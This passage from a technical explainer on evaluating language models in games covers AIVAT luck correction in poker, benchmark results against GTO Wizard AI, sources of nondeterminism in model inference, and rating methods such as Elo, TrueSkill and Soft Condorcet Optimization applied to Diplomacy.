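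3. Subtract the estimate for the card that did come. The difference is a correction, which is negative after good luck and positive after bad luck.
4. Do the same for every choice by a player whose strategy is known, using the probabilities with which that player picks each action.
5. Replace the raw result with its average over all the private cards the known player could have held, weighted by how likely each is given that player's actions.
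6. Add all the corrections to this average.

A one-card example shows why the average stays correct. A player has a 20% chance of getting a helpful card and winning 100 chips, and otherwise loses 30. An inaccurate value function estimates the two situations at +80 and −20, which average to 0.2 × 80 − 0.8 × 20 = 0.

| Final card | Chance | Raw result | Estimate | Correction | Adjusted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
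| Helpful | 20% | +100 | +80 | −80 | +20 |
| Any other | 80% | −30 | −20 | +20 | −10 |
| Average | | −4 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| Standard deviation | | 52 | | | 12 |

The adjusted result has the same average as the raw one but less than a quarter of the standard deviation. The average stays the same because each correction is the average estimate over the possible cards minus the estimate for the card dealt, which comes to zero in the long run. Even an absurd value function introduces no bias, though it can make the result less precise. With estimates of −20 for the helpful card and +5 for the others, the average would still be −4, but the standard deviation would rise from 52 to 62.

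The covariance formula also applies to AIVAT, which subtracts an estimate of luck from the raw result, while mirroring subtracts the result of a second playing. In the example, the raw result has a variance of 2,704, the luck estimate has a variance of 1,600, and their covariance is 2,080. The adjusted variance is 2,704 + 1,600 − 2 × 2,080 = 144, which gives a standard deviation of 12.

Burch and colleagues tested the method on a million hands between two copies of the same program:

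| What the estimate corrects for | Standard deviation in chips | Hands needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 26.0 | 100% |
| Cards only | 21.3 | 67% |
| Cards, with partial averaging over one player's private cards and actions | 16.1 | 38% |
| Full AIVAT, one player's strategy known | 8.1 | 10% |

Full AIVAT cut the standard deviation to less than a third of its original value, so the same precision took about a tenth of the data. Correcting for the cards alone reduced the number of hands needed by only a third, because much of the luck in poker comes from which actions the players happen to take.

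AIVAT is difficult to use when two language models play each other, because researchers can't see how often a commercial model would bluff in a given situation. They can use only its correction for the cards. Game Arena could have added that correction to its mirrored episodes, but the gain would have been modest because mirroring also removes card luck.

### Language models against a known opponent

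AIVAT works much better against a program that reports its own probabilities. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) had each language model play 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, a program that plays close to a Nash equilibrium. In two-player poker, a player who follows such an equilibrium exactly and plays both seats equally often cannot lose on average. The stacks were 200 big blinds, and the models did not need to remember earlier hands.

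The raw results would have been badly misleading:

| Model | Raw result | Luck-adjusted result with 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 ± 6.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 ± 7.3 |
| GPT-5.3, high reasoning | −22.2 | −18.2 ± 7.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 ± 8.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −12.5 | −22.3 ± 10.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −44.7 | −30.1 ± 7.5 |
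| Grok 4 | −85.7 | −60.0 ± 15.1 |

Claude Opus 4.6 won chips from GTO Wizard AI, an opponent it should lose to. Averaging over the hands GTO Wizard AI could have held lowers Claude's result from 20.9 to 5.6. Subtracting another 7.2 for lucky cards and 18.8 for opponent choices that happened to favor Claude leaves a loss of about 20.

The first five entries are too close to rank. In Provost and colleagues' main table, the margins for GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 are one standard error, while the others are about two, so the GPT models look more precisely measured than they are. The table above uses the standard errors in their appendix to put all the margins on the same scale.

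Grok 4 finished 42 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro in Game Arena, but 30 points behind it (±17) when both played GTO Wizard AI. The change of opponents probably contributed, because Grok 4's aggression earned most against weak players and GTO Wizard AI is not weak. Stacks, prompts and memory also differed, so the opponents may not be the only cause. AIVAT corrects a rating for luck, but the rating still depends on who the opponents were.

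### Tenfold or thirtyfold

*PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) used the same benchmark to test whether expert advice helps language models play. The software classifies the position, picks out relevant advice from a library written by poker players, and gives the model a short list of reasonable actions. With this help, GPT-5.5's loss fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands. If the published margins are single standard errors, as labelled in the results table, the improvement is 7.5 with a standard error of 3.3. With ten times the variance, the standard error would be about 10, too large to detect the improvement.

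Li and colleagues say the variance falls about thirtyfold, which would make 5,000 hands as informative as about 150,000 without the reduction. At their prices, playing 150,000 hands would cost between $10,500 and $45,000 for each version of an agent. Provost and colleagues claim only a tenfold reduction for the same system, which would make 5,000 hands as informative as 50,000.

Both figures may be right for different players. Provost and colleagues' results allow a rough check, because the gap between a raw and an adjusted result is the luck that AIVAT removed. Across all 15 language-model entries, this gap is typically 25 big blinds per 100 hands, and the adjusted results have a typical standard error of 7.4. If the removed luck and the remaining noise are unrelated, the original variance was (25² + 7.4²) / 7.4², or about 12 times the adjusted one. For the nine strongest entries, the same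 calculation gives about 29 times. Nine matches are too few to estimate this ratio precisely, but a larger reduction for strong players makes sense because the value estimates should fit their play better. Burch and colleagues also found smaller reductions when a player's style did not match the value function.

### Value functions chosen too late

The proof that AIVAT is unbiased requires a value function that does not depend on the results. In the one-card example, suppose someone sets the estimates after seeing that the helpful card was dealt. If they set the estimate for that card 1,000 chips below the estimate for the others, the correction for this hand is 0.8 × 1,000 = +800 chips. They could get any other correction by changing the gap between the estimates.

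In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) deliberately adjusted the value function to minimize the variance on 10,000 hands that the poker program Pluribus had played against professionals. The resulting estimates had every player winning more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because the players can only win chips from one another. Kim and Sandholm then adjusted the function separately for each player and each conclusion, and got overwhelming statistical evidence both that all 14 players had won and that all 14 had lost.

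The remedy is to finalize the value function before anyone looks at the evaluation data. Kim and Sandholm know of no earlier study that broke this rule, and they don't dispute the original result for Pluribus. In that result, the AIVAT correction reduced the standard error from 8.8 to 2.5 big blinds per 100 hands and changed the estimate from a loss of 7.0 to a win of 4.8.

A value function may also fail to help even when it is applied only to hands outside its training sample. Kim and Sandholm trained one on a small sample of hands and applied it to other hands, correcting for cards only, and the standard error rose from 8.8 to 9.9. Giving less weight to hands where the value function was uncertain reduced the standard error to 7.5, but may have introduced a small bias.

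### What carries over to Diplomacy

Diplomacy has no deck, so players can't replay the same deal. Two games with the same powers and models begin identically but can diverge with the first message, so their results should have little covariance beyond what the seats and the models' strengths contribute.

Schmid (2021) notes in *Search in Imperfect Information Games* that AIVAT can evaluate any game. Diplomacy has one chance event with known probabilities, the draw for powers. Burch and colleagues treated the assignment of seats in poker as such an event and gave it its own correction. If France is worth 19.7% among equal players, compared with the average of 14.3%, the correction in Diplomacy would subtract 5.4 points from the score of a player who drew France. But the powers account for only about 1% of the variance, so almost all the noise would remain.

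Most of that noise comes from the players' choices. AIVAT could correct for the actions of a scripted opponent that reports its probabilities. The probability of a language model's orders isn't available in the same way, because the model might reach the same orders through countless different chains of reasoning. An organiser could instead ask the model for extra sets of orders from the same position, for example ten, score all of them with a value function, and subtract the score of the orders played from the average of the extra ones. This correction also averages zero, since the extra orders come from the same distribution as the real ones. It would require ten more replies per decision, similar to replaying a single phase, and would reduce the number of games needed only with a good value function for full-press Diplomacy. A poor one would add noise, as it did for Kim and Sandholm.

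### Why identical prompts get different replies

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the software chooses among them. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that this should in theory make the reply repeatable.

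In practice it often doesn't, because computers round their intermediate results, so the order of addition can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one comes first.

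Rounding can make replies vary only if the computer adds numbers in a different order each time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes why the order changes, which researchers at Thinking Machines Lab identified in 2025. Providers process prompts from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The reply to a prompt can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

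*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) examines requests sent one at a time, so that batching cannot vary. The model's arithmetic can still change when the server reuses stored work from an earlier prompt with the same beginning. The paper also cites a study in which changing only the software that runs the model moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites evidence that processor type, processor count and arithmetic precision can alter the accuracy of reasoning models at temperature zero.

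Such differences are rare for any one token. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of replies requested from OpenAI's models with fixed seeds diverged at only a few positions. But games involve many tokens. If one token in 100,000 changes, and a poker episode takes 300 decisions of 1,000 tokens each, the chance of at least one change is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^300,000, or about 95%. Many changes would be harmless rewordings, but one that turns a fold into a raise changes the rest of the episode.

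Most tournaments don't run at temperature zero. Game Arena used each provider's default settings, and Li and colleagues used temperature 1.0 because the models' extended reasoning modes required it. At these settings, most of the variation in replies comes from deliberate random sampling. The numerical differences still have an effect. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that they shift the token probabilities themselves and affect longer replies more.

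Setting the temperature to zero to make results repeatable could also weaken a player. A good poker player sometimes bluffs and sometimes folds with similar hands, and Provost and colleagues already consider language models too predictable. If people will use a model at its normal settings, its expected result should average over the randomness at those settings.

### Which seeds to fix

Organisers can control the randomness of the game but only part of the randomness of the models:

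| Source of randomness | What an organiser can do |
|---|---|
| Deck order, secret roles, draw for seats | Fix with a seed and reuse for every model |
| Tie-breaks and scripted players | Fix with a seed |
| Order of messages | Collect all messages in a round and deliver them together |
| Sampling by a model on the organiser's own computers | Fix with a seed and software that adds in the same order for every batch |
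| Sampling by a commercial model | Request a seed where possible, and log every reply |
| Provider's hardware, batching and updates | Log the time, the model version and any identifier the provider returns |
| Delays, timeouts and retries | Log, and apply the same rule to every model |

Message order matters in Diplomacy because a harness that passes on each message as it arrives lets the faster model speak first, and a model's speed depends partly on its provider's workload that day. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI accepts a seed but warns that identical requests may still produce different replies. OpenAI also returns a "system fingerprint" that helps users notice changes to its servers. Organisers who run models on their own computers can get exactly repeatable output with special software, provided they keep the software and hardware unchanged. Even then, a model's replies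 will repeat only as long as its opponents' do.

Two games with the same seed can still end up with different cards if the program draws all its random numbers from one sequence, because an extra tie-break in one game shifts every later draw. Game Arena avoided this by shuffling the decks before play. Using a separate seed for each deal and each tie-break has the same effect.

Organisers should use many seeds and give the same ones to every model. A result from a single seed may hold only for that seed, even if the comparison looks fair, just as replays of one Diplomacy position all share its peculiarities. Suppose A's true advantage over B varies between decks with a standard deviation of 20 big blinds per 100 hands, and one mirrored pair of episodes adds noise with a standard deviation of 60. Playing 100 pairs on one deck then gives a standard error of 20.9, while spreading them over 100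 decks reduces it to 6.3 for the same number of hands. If a single seed is used and made public, developers can also tune their prompts to its cards.

Game Arena checked for a similar problem in chess. Every game in its first contest began from the standard starting position, and the models kept playing the same opening, the Sicilian Defence. The organisers added a second contest in which games began from 20 popular openings. Only the top two models, which were nearly level in both contests, changed places, so the single starting position had little effect on the ranking.

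## Rating players from seven-player games

A plain average ranks models fairly if they all play the same seats against the same opponents. Gaming sites and open leagues can't arrange that, because their players come and go and some meet much stronger opponents than others. Rating systems deal with this by estimating all players' strengths jointly, so beating a strong player counts for more than beating a weak one.

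*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) compares rating methods on 31,049 Diplomacy games that people played on webDiplomacy between 2008 and 2019. The games are a demanding test because they involve 52,958 players, so the average player appears in only 31,049 × 7 / 52,958 = 4.1 of them. Each game brings together 21 pairs of players, so at most 652,029 of the 1.4 billion possible pairs ever met, or about 0.05%. Any method therefore has to compare most players through long chains of shared opponents.

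### Elo, one game at a time

Arpad Elo designed the best-known rating system for chess. It gives each player a single number. If A's rating is r_A and B's is r_B, A's expected score against B is

**E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A) / 400))**

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. After the game, each player's rating changes by

**K × (actual score − expected score)**

where K controls how much one game matters. *Computing Your Skill* (2010), a programmer's guide to rating systems, gives an example with K = 24, in which a player rated 1200 loses to one rated 1000:

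1. The rating difference gives 10^(−200/400) = 0.316.
2. The favourite's expected score is 1 / 1.316 = 0.76.
3. The favourite's rating changes by 24 × (0 − 0.76) = −18.
4. The new ratings are 1182 and 1018.

Final Elo ratings depend on the order of the games. Suppose A and B start with equal ratings and each wins 10 of their 20 games. If A wins the first ten and B the last ten, Elo with K = 24 leaves B 89 points ahead. Reversing the order leaves A ahead by the same amount.

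Giving recent games more weight makes some sense for people, because someone who keeps winning lately has probably improved. But a language model with fixed weights doesn't learn between games unless its harness gives it a memory, so the order of its results is just luck. Roland Daynauth, who led a University of Michigan study of ranking methods, makes this point in Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips*. Models can also play many games at the same time, so their games may not have a meaningful order.

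Elo ratings also keep fluctuating, however many games a model plays. If a model of constant strength plays only equally strong opponents with known ratings, its own rating will fluctuate around the right value with a standard deviation of about 46 points when K is 24. A smaller K reduces the fluctuation but makes a new model's rating slower to reach the right level.

Players can exploit the order in which their games finish. *Rating system for asymmetric multiplayer games* (2015), by the operator of a board game site, describes players who rush to finish the games they are losing and stall the ones they are winning, so that their wins come last and count for more.

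### Fitting all the games at once

The alternative is the Bradley–Terry model, which chooses the ratings that make the whole set of results most probable. It uses the same formula as Elo for the chance that A beats B. If A beats B in 15 of 20 games, in any order, the best-fitting chance is 75%, which corresponds to a rating difference of 400 × log₁₀(3) ≈ 191 points.

With more players, a computer can find the ratings by repeating a simple calculation:

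1. Give every player a strength g = 10^(r/400), starting at 1.
2. For each game a player has played, calculate 1 / (the player's strength + the opponent's strength), and add these up.
3. Divide the player's number of wins by this sum to get a new strength.
4. Repeat for everyone until the strengths stop changing.

In the example, A's new strength is 15 / (20 × ½) = 1.5 and B's is 5 / (20 × ½) = 0.5. Their ratio is already 3, and another round leaves both strengths unchanged. At the solution, every player's expected number of wins equals the actual number.

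*Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) shows that an Elo update is one small step towards the Bradley–Terry solution, using only the latest game. Elo takes each step once, while a batch fit repeats the steps until the ratings best fit all the games, so the batch fit becomes more precise with more data. Against equally strong opponents with known ratings, its standard error is about 347 / √*n* points after *n* two-player games, or 11 points after 1,000 games.

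A batch fit can't assign a finite rating to a player who has won every game, because a higher rating always fits the record better. With about four games per player, such records are common. Gray and colleagues rated human Diplomacy players with a similar fit but added a penalty for ratings far from zero. They judged the results more plausible than those of Elo or TrueSkill.

The Michigan study compared four ranking methods by how well they predicted withheld results. According to Michigan Engineering, Elo's rankings depended heavily on settings such as K. Bradley–Terry has no such settings, but it was accurate only when every model had a similar number of comparisons. Glicko, a relative of Elo that also tracks the uncertainty of each rating, was the most consistent when those numbers were uneven.

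In a tournament where every pair of models meets equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks the models by total wins, so organisers can get the same ranking by counting wins. Fitting Bradley–Terry is worthwhile when some models have faced harder opponents than others.

### Twenty-one results from one game

Elo and Bradley–Terry were made for two-player games. To use them for Diplomacy, Lanctot and colleagues ordered the seven players by their final number of supply centres and treated each game as 21 two-player results (7 × 6 / 2). The first-placed player gets six wins, the second gets five wins and one loss, and so on.

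This is a reasonable way to estimate ratings, but it exaggerates how much evidence there is. A player who finishes above one opponent has probably had a good game and is likely to finish above the others too. Among seven equal players, the chance of finishing above any given opponent is ½, but it rises to ⅔ for someone who has already finished above another. The effect on the standard error follows in four steps:

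1. If all finishing orders are equally likely, a player beats 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 opponents with equal probability.
2. The average is 3, and the variance is (9 + 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 + 9) / 7 = 4.
3. Six independent games between equal players would have a variance of only 6 × ¼ = 1.5.
4. The true variance is 4 / 1.5 = 2.67 times as large, so the true standard error is √2.67 = 1.63 times as large.

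Software that treats the 21 results as independent will therefore report intervals that are much too narrow. A supposed 95% interval would contain the true value only about 77% of the time. For a game with *n* players, the reported variance is too small by a factor of (*n* + 1) / 3. This factor is 1 for two players, so the variance is correct, and 1.67 for four.

A 42-game tournament produces 882 pairwise results, but by this calculation they are worth about 330 independent ones. The real number may be different, because alliances in Diplomacy make some players rise and fall together. Bootstrapping whole games accounts for both kinds of dependence without a formula, because each redraw keeps all 21 results from a game together.

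Scoring each game as a set of pairwise comparisons can also give single games too much influence on the ratings. With K = 24 and seven equally rated players, the winner would gain 6 × 12 = 72 points from one game and the last-place player would lose 72. Averaging the six comparisons instead of adding them reduces each change to 12 points.

webDiplomacy's own system, Ghost-Rating, avoids pairs altogether. *How exactly does it work?*, an explanation by its inventor, describes an Elo-style update in which the seven results of a game add up to one. The expected result depends on all seven ratings. If the players are equally rated and the multiplier is 35, a solo winner gains 35 × (1 − 1/7) = 30 points and each of the others loses 5.

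### TrueSkill's bell curves

Microsoft built TrueSkill for its Xbox Live service, where many games have more than two players or involve teams. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel's *TrueSkill* replaces the single rating with a bell curve that shows how probable each skill level is for a player. The curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ, and new players start with μ = 25 and σ = 25/3, or about 8.33.

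In each game, a player's performance equals the player's skill plus random noise with standard deviation β, which is 4.17 by default. Whoever performs best wins. After a game between two players, the system asks which skills would make this result likely and adjusts both curves. Without draws, the update is

**c² = 2β² + σ²(winner) + σ²(loser)**

**t = (μ(winner) − μ(loser)) / c**

**v = φ(t) / Φ(t) and w = v × (v + t)**

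**winner's μ rises by σ²(winner) × v / c, and loser's μ falls by σ²(loser) × v / c**

**each player's σ² is multiplied by 1 − σ² × w / c²**

Here φ(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at *t*, and Φ(t) is the area under it to the left of *t*. The factor *v* measures how surprising a result is, so it is close to zero when a clear favourite wins and large when the favourite loses.

For two new players, the calculation is:

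1. σ² is 69.4 for both players and β² is 17.4, so c² = 34.7 + 69.4 + 69.4 = 173.6 and c = 13.2.
2. The means are equal, so t = 0, v = 0.798 and w = 0.637.
3. The winner gains 69.4 × 0.798 / 13.2 = 4.2, which gives μ = 29.2. The loser falls to 20.8.
4. Each σ² shrinks by a factor of 1 − 0.4 × 0.637 = 0.745, so σ falls from 8.33 to 7.19.

The size of the change in a player's rating depends on how uncertain that rating is. If a newcomer beats a veteran with μ = 25 and σ = 1.5, the newcomer gains 5.4 points and the veteran loses only 0.2. Elo would need a different K for each player to produce such unequal changes.

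For a seven-player game, TrueSkill assumes that the players performed in the order they finished, with the winner performing best. It compares only the six pairs of players who finished next to each other, because those comparisons determine the other 15. The calculation is complicated because raising the estimate for the player in second place also affects the comparison with third place. It also produces curves that are not exactly bell-shaped. Herbrich and colleagues replace each of these curves with a bell curve of the same mean and variance, and work back and forth along the finishing order, updating the estimates until they stop changing.

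If seven newcomers play one game without draws, the exact answer, which this procedure approximates, is:

| Place | μ | σ | μ − 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.1 | 6.0 | 17.2 |
| 2 | 30.6 | 5.3 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 27.6 | 5.1 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 25.0 | 5.1 | 9.8 |
| 5 | 22.4 | 5.1 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 19.4 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 14.9 | 6.0 | −3.0 |

TrueSkill treats a game's full finishing order as one event, not as 21 independent pairwise results. But it assumes that the noise in each player's performance is independent of the others', which is doubtful in a game of alliances.

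Herbrich and colleagues tested TrueSkill on thousands of games of the shooter Halo 2. In eight-player games, it put 30.8% of the results in the wrong order, compared with 32.1% for Elo. In games between small teams, Elo was slightly better, with 34.9% against 35.2%. TrueSkill's main advantage was that it needed fewer games to rate a player. For two highly rated players the paper uses as examples, it found the right level after about ten games, while Elo took much longer.

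### What sigma leaves out

σ measures only the uncertainty that remains if TrueSkill's assumptions are correct, so it is not a complete margin of error. It also doesn't describe how consistent a player is, because the scatter from game to game is β, which is the same for every player. TrueSkill would not have captured the large difference in noise between Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro in Kaggle's poker tournament.

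The default settings also imply that skill matters a lot. With σ twice as large as β, the better of two random newcomers should win about 85% of the time. That is probably too high for full-press Diplomacy between good models, so the first few games would move the ratings too far. σ does not account for bias either, so if a model always has the best seat, σ will shrink around a rating that is too high.

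Another setting adds a little uncertainty before every game, in case the player has changed. It keeps σ from falling below about 0.8 in two-player games between equals. If a model's weights are fixed, organisers should set this setting to zero and, preferably, fit all the games together. If a provider updates a model during the tournament, entering the new version as a separate player is safer.

Xbox Live displayed μ − 3σ, a cautious estimate, so that nobody could top the leaderboard after a few lucky games. This score combines a player's estimated strength with the amount of evidence for it. A model with μ = 29 and σ = 2 gets 23 points, while one with μ = 27 and σ = 1 gets 24. The second model ranks higher despite its lower μ, perhaps only because it has played more games. A research table should give μ and σ separately.

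### Adding the seat

Both systems can include seat effects. Elo and Bradley–Terry can add a seat value, *b*, to each player's rating, as Bakhtin and colleagues did for the powers. If A plays seat S and B plays seat T, A's expected score is

**E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B + b_T − r_A − b_S) / 400))**

If the fitted seat values for France (+59) and England (−43) also held in a pairwise Elo system with K = 24, a player who finished above an equally rated opponent would gain 8.6 points as France against England but 15.4 as England against France. Without the seat term, the player would gain 12 in either seat.

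TrueSkill treats a seat, such as France, as a teammate of the person playing it. It adds their performances together and updates both ratings after the game.

*Rating system for asymmetric multiplayer games* tested both versions on Terra Mystica, a board game for up to five players with 20 very different factions. Players choose their own factions, which had led to a circular argument on the site. Some people thought that certain factions won because good players liked them, and others thought that certain players looked good because they chose strong factions. Estimating both at once can separate the two explanations. The author calculated ratings from older games and used them to predict about 30,000 later pairwise results. Lower totals of squared errors are better, and predicting 50% every time gives 7,386:

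| Method | Without factions | With factions |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, repeated over all games | 6,612 | 6,471 |
| TrueSkill | 6,658 | 6,474 |

Accounting for factions improved both methods much more than switching between the methods did. It increased Elo's improvement over guessing by 18% and TrueSkill's by 25%. Giving each faction a separate rating on each of the game's three maps lowered the errors a little further, to 6,437 and 6,441. The author could not calculate confidence intervals, so the tiny differences between Elo and TrueSkill may be due to chance.

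The site's system also ignores the faction when a player drops out, because the faction didn't cause the dropout. The same rule would suit a language model that times out, if the timeout is unrelated to its seat.

A seat term works only if players change seats. If one model always plays France and another always plays Italy, the data determine only the sum of each model's rating and its seat's value. Adding 50 points to the first model's rating and subtracting 50 from France's value would leave the fit unchanged. Software may still print separate values, but they come from the penalty or the starting values rather than the games. Even with enough movement between seats, the seat values need a fixed reference point, such as an average of zero.

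The number of games also affects how precisely each power's average score can be estimated. If a single score has a standard deviation of about 28 percentage points, as in Bakhtin and colleagues' tournament, the standard error is about 0.2 points with 31,049 games and 4.3 points with 42. An error of 4.3 points is larger than most of the differences between powers. But a 42-game tournament with a balanced schedule can rank players without a seat term.

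Leaving the term out has little effect on most players' ratings in the human data. The values that Bakhtin and colleagues fitted have a standard deviation of 33 Elo points. Over four games with random powers, that adds a typical error of 33 / √4 = 17 points, compared with a chance error of over 100 points in a rating from so few games. However, someone who always played France would seem about 69 points better than equally good opponents spread over the other six powers. In games with secret roles, some researchers go further and give each player a separate rating for each role.

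### Each game as a ballot

In 2023, Lanctot and colleagues proposed a different approach, Voting-as-Evaluation, which treats each game as a voter whose ballot ranks the seven players. Deciding who is best then becomes a problem of how to count ballots, which people have studied for centuries.

Voting methods can solve a problem that arises when a tournament includes many similar players. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. If the tournament contains ten copies of B, Elo predicts that A will beat C only about 63% of the time, because most of the data come from close games against B. This could easily happen in a tournament with several versions of one language model. Some voting methods guarantee that adding copies of a candidate will not change who wins.

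The method that did best on the Diplomacy games, Copeland's, doesn't have this guarantee. It compares each player with every other player:

**score = opponents beaten more often than not + ½ × opponents tied with**

In an example with five ballots and three players, two ballots rank the players A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B. C is ahead of both A and B on three of the five ballots, so C gets 2 points. A is ahead of B on all five and gets 1 point, and B gets none. C is also the Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every other candidate head to head.

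Elo would put A first in this example, because A has seven pairwise wins and C has six. Whether A or C should rank first depends on what the ranking is for. C is the better choice for a match against either A or B, but A never finishes last, which may matter more in a game with several players.

To test the methods, Lanctot and colleagues split the games at random 50 times. Each time, they ranked the players using 28,049 games and predicted the finishing orders of the other 3,000. They measured error as the number of player pairs per game, out of 21, that they predicted in the wrong order. Copeland's method made the fewest errors, significantly fewer than Elo. Approval voting, which gives a point to everyone in the top two or top three, also beat Elo. The Borda count, which gives six points for first place, five for second and so on, did significantly worse.

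Copeland's success is surprising because the method becomes very crude when data is this sparse. It counts two players who never met as tied, so almost everyone gets about half of the possible points. Scores differ only by half the difference between the number of opponents a player beat and the number they lost to, regardless of how strong those opponents were.

The number of games affects the Copeland score. Suppose one player finished above 15 opponents and below 9 in four games, and another finished above 130 and below 110 in forty. The second player has a lower success rate, 54% against 63%, but gets a higher Copeland score because its margin is 20 instead of 6. This may help predictions, since the first player's record could easily be luck, but it would be unfair in a tournament where some models played more games than others.

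### Soft Condorcet Optimization

The Kemeny–Young method chooses the ranking that disagrees with the ballots on the fewest pairs, instead of counting points. In the example, the order C, A, B disagrees with each of the two A, B, C ballots on two pairs and with the other three ballots on none, which makes four disagreements. The order A, C, B has five. A computer can check all 5,040 possible orders of seven models, but checking every order of 52,958 players is impossible.

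Soft Condorcet Optimization makes the search manageable. Lanctot and colleagues give each player a rating and replace the count of disagreements with a smooth version:

**loss = sum over all pairs in all games of 1 / (1 + e^((winner's rating − loser's rating) / τ))**

Each term is close to 0 when the ratings agree with the result and close to 1 when they don't. The number τ controls how sharply the term changes between these values. Because the loss is smooth, a computer can start with equal ratings, take a small batch of games, and move each rating slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this hundreds of thousands of times.

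The formula looks like Elo's, but it treats upsets differently. The table compares the penalties for one result if both methods use the same rating scale:

| Winner's rating minus loser's | Soft Condorcet penalty | Bradley–Terry penalty |
|---|---|---|
| +400 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| −400 | 0.91 | 2.40 |
| −800 | 0.99 | 4.62 |

Bradley–Terry penalises an extreme upset heavily, so one unusual game can change a rating a lot. Under Soft Condorcet Optimization, each upset adds at most 1 to the loss. If there is a Condorcet winner, minimising the loss gives that player the highest rating allowed, but the optimization may get stuck before reaching the minimum. In tests on thousands of sets of rankings, the method put the Condorcet winner first at least 92% of the time with up to 500 candidates, but only 56% of the time with more.

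The paper also includes a variant that uses the Fenchel–Young loss. It adds random noise to the ratings, sorts the players in a game by the result, and compares that order with the actual finishing order. If a player finished second but came fifth in the noisy sort, their rating rises in proportion to the three-place difference. This version can't get stuck in a local minimum, but like Elo it may not rank the Condorcet winner first.

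Both versions predicted the Diplomacy games better than earlier methods. The test again used 50 splits with 3,000 held-out games, but every player in the held-out games now had to appear at least once in the remaining games.

| Method | Wrong pairs per game, out of 21 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 10.5 | 50.0% |
| Plurality (counting first places) | 8.57 | 59.2% |
| Elo, fitted to all games | 8.34 | 60.3% |
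| Copeland | 8.34 | 60.3% |
| Soft Condorcet | 8.10 | 61.4% |
| Fenchel–Young variant | 8.05 | 61.7% |

Copeland's earlier advantage over Elo has disappeared. It may have come from how the two methods placed players with no earlier games, but this is unclear from the papers.

Soft Condorcet Optimization's advantage over Elo is small, about one more correctly ordered pair every four games, and may be slightly exaggerated. Its errors fell to 8.10 and 8.05 and then rose as optimization continued, probably because the ratings had begun to fit noise in the data. Those low points were identified from the held-out games themselves, and in real use nobody would know when to stop. Elo was fitted as closely as possible to games in which most players had short records. A penalty on extreme ratings, like the one Gray and colleagues used, might have closed some of the gap. However, Soft Condorcet Optimization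 also beat Elo when both methods processed each game only once, as long as Soft Condorcet Optimization used large enough steps.

The results are weak evidence about a typical language model tournament, where a few models meet many times. In simulations with 20 players and four-player games, Soft Condorcet Optimization came closest to the true ranking when at least 59% of the pairs had never met. When players were assigned to games at random, Elo did about as well. In a balanced 42-game Diplomacy schedule, every pair meets at least once.

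### Margins and powers

A ballot records only the order of the players. Three survivors who finish with 16, 12 and 6 centres produce the same ballot as three who finish with 13, 12 and 9, although the leader's sum-of-squares score is 58.7% in the first case and 42.9% in the second. A solo also looks the same as first place in a draw. Eliminated players all have zero centres, and ordering them by random tie-breaks adds errors that no method can avoid.

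Pairwise Elo and TrueSkill also ignore score margins. The operator of the Terra Mystica site chose to ignore them because players rewarded for something other than winning will start to pursue it. That is less of a concern for language models that never see their ratings. Bakhtin and colleagues' model predicts each player's share of the score, so it takes margins into account.

The ballot methods also lack Elo's ability to predict results. A difference of 191 Elo points means a 75% chance of winning, but Copeland scores and Soft Condorcet ratings are only meant to rank players. Neither comes with a confidence interval, although organisers can get one by bootstrapping whole games.

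Neither Voting-as-Evaluation nor Soft Condorcet Optimization corrects for the power each player had. A ballot that ranks one player above another is the same whether the higher-ranked player had France or Italy. Soft Condorcet Optimization could easily include a seat term in the rating difference, as in Elo. Copeland's method only counts wins, so it would need a balanced schedule instead.

Correcting for each player's assigned power might improve predictions as much as Soft Condorcet Optimization did. Suppose Turkey finishes above Austria in proportion to their average scores in Gray and colleagues' human games (18.2% and 11.0%), or 62% of the time, and likewise for the other powers. Then predictions based only on the powers would get about 1.2 more pairs right per game than guessing. Elo, which uses only the players' identities, gets 2.2 more right than guessing. If the two kinds of information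 are independent and normally distributed, adding the powers to Elo would prevent about 0.3 errors per game, roughly as many as Soft Condorcet Optimization did. This estimate may be too high, because average scores depend heavily on a few big wins. The Diplomacy records list every player's power, so researchers could check it directly.

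## Secret roles in Werewolf and Mafia

France and Italy are unequal in Diplomacy, but both have to capture centres, find allies and attack rivals. In Werewolf, players have different tasks depending on their role. The werewolves know who is on their side and must lie about it, while the others try to work out who is lying. A model can be good at one task and bad at the other, so using the same seat value for every model may not be enough.

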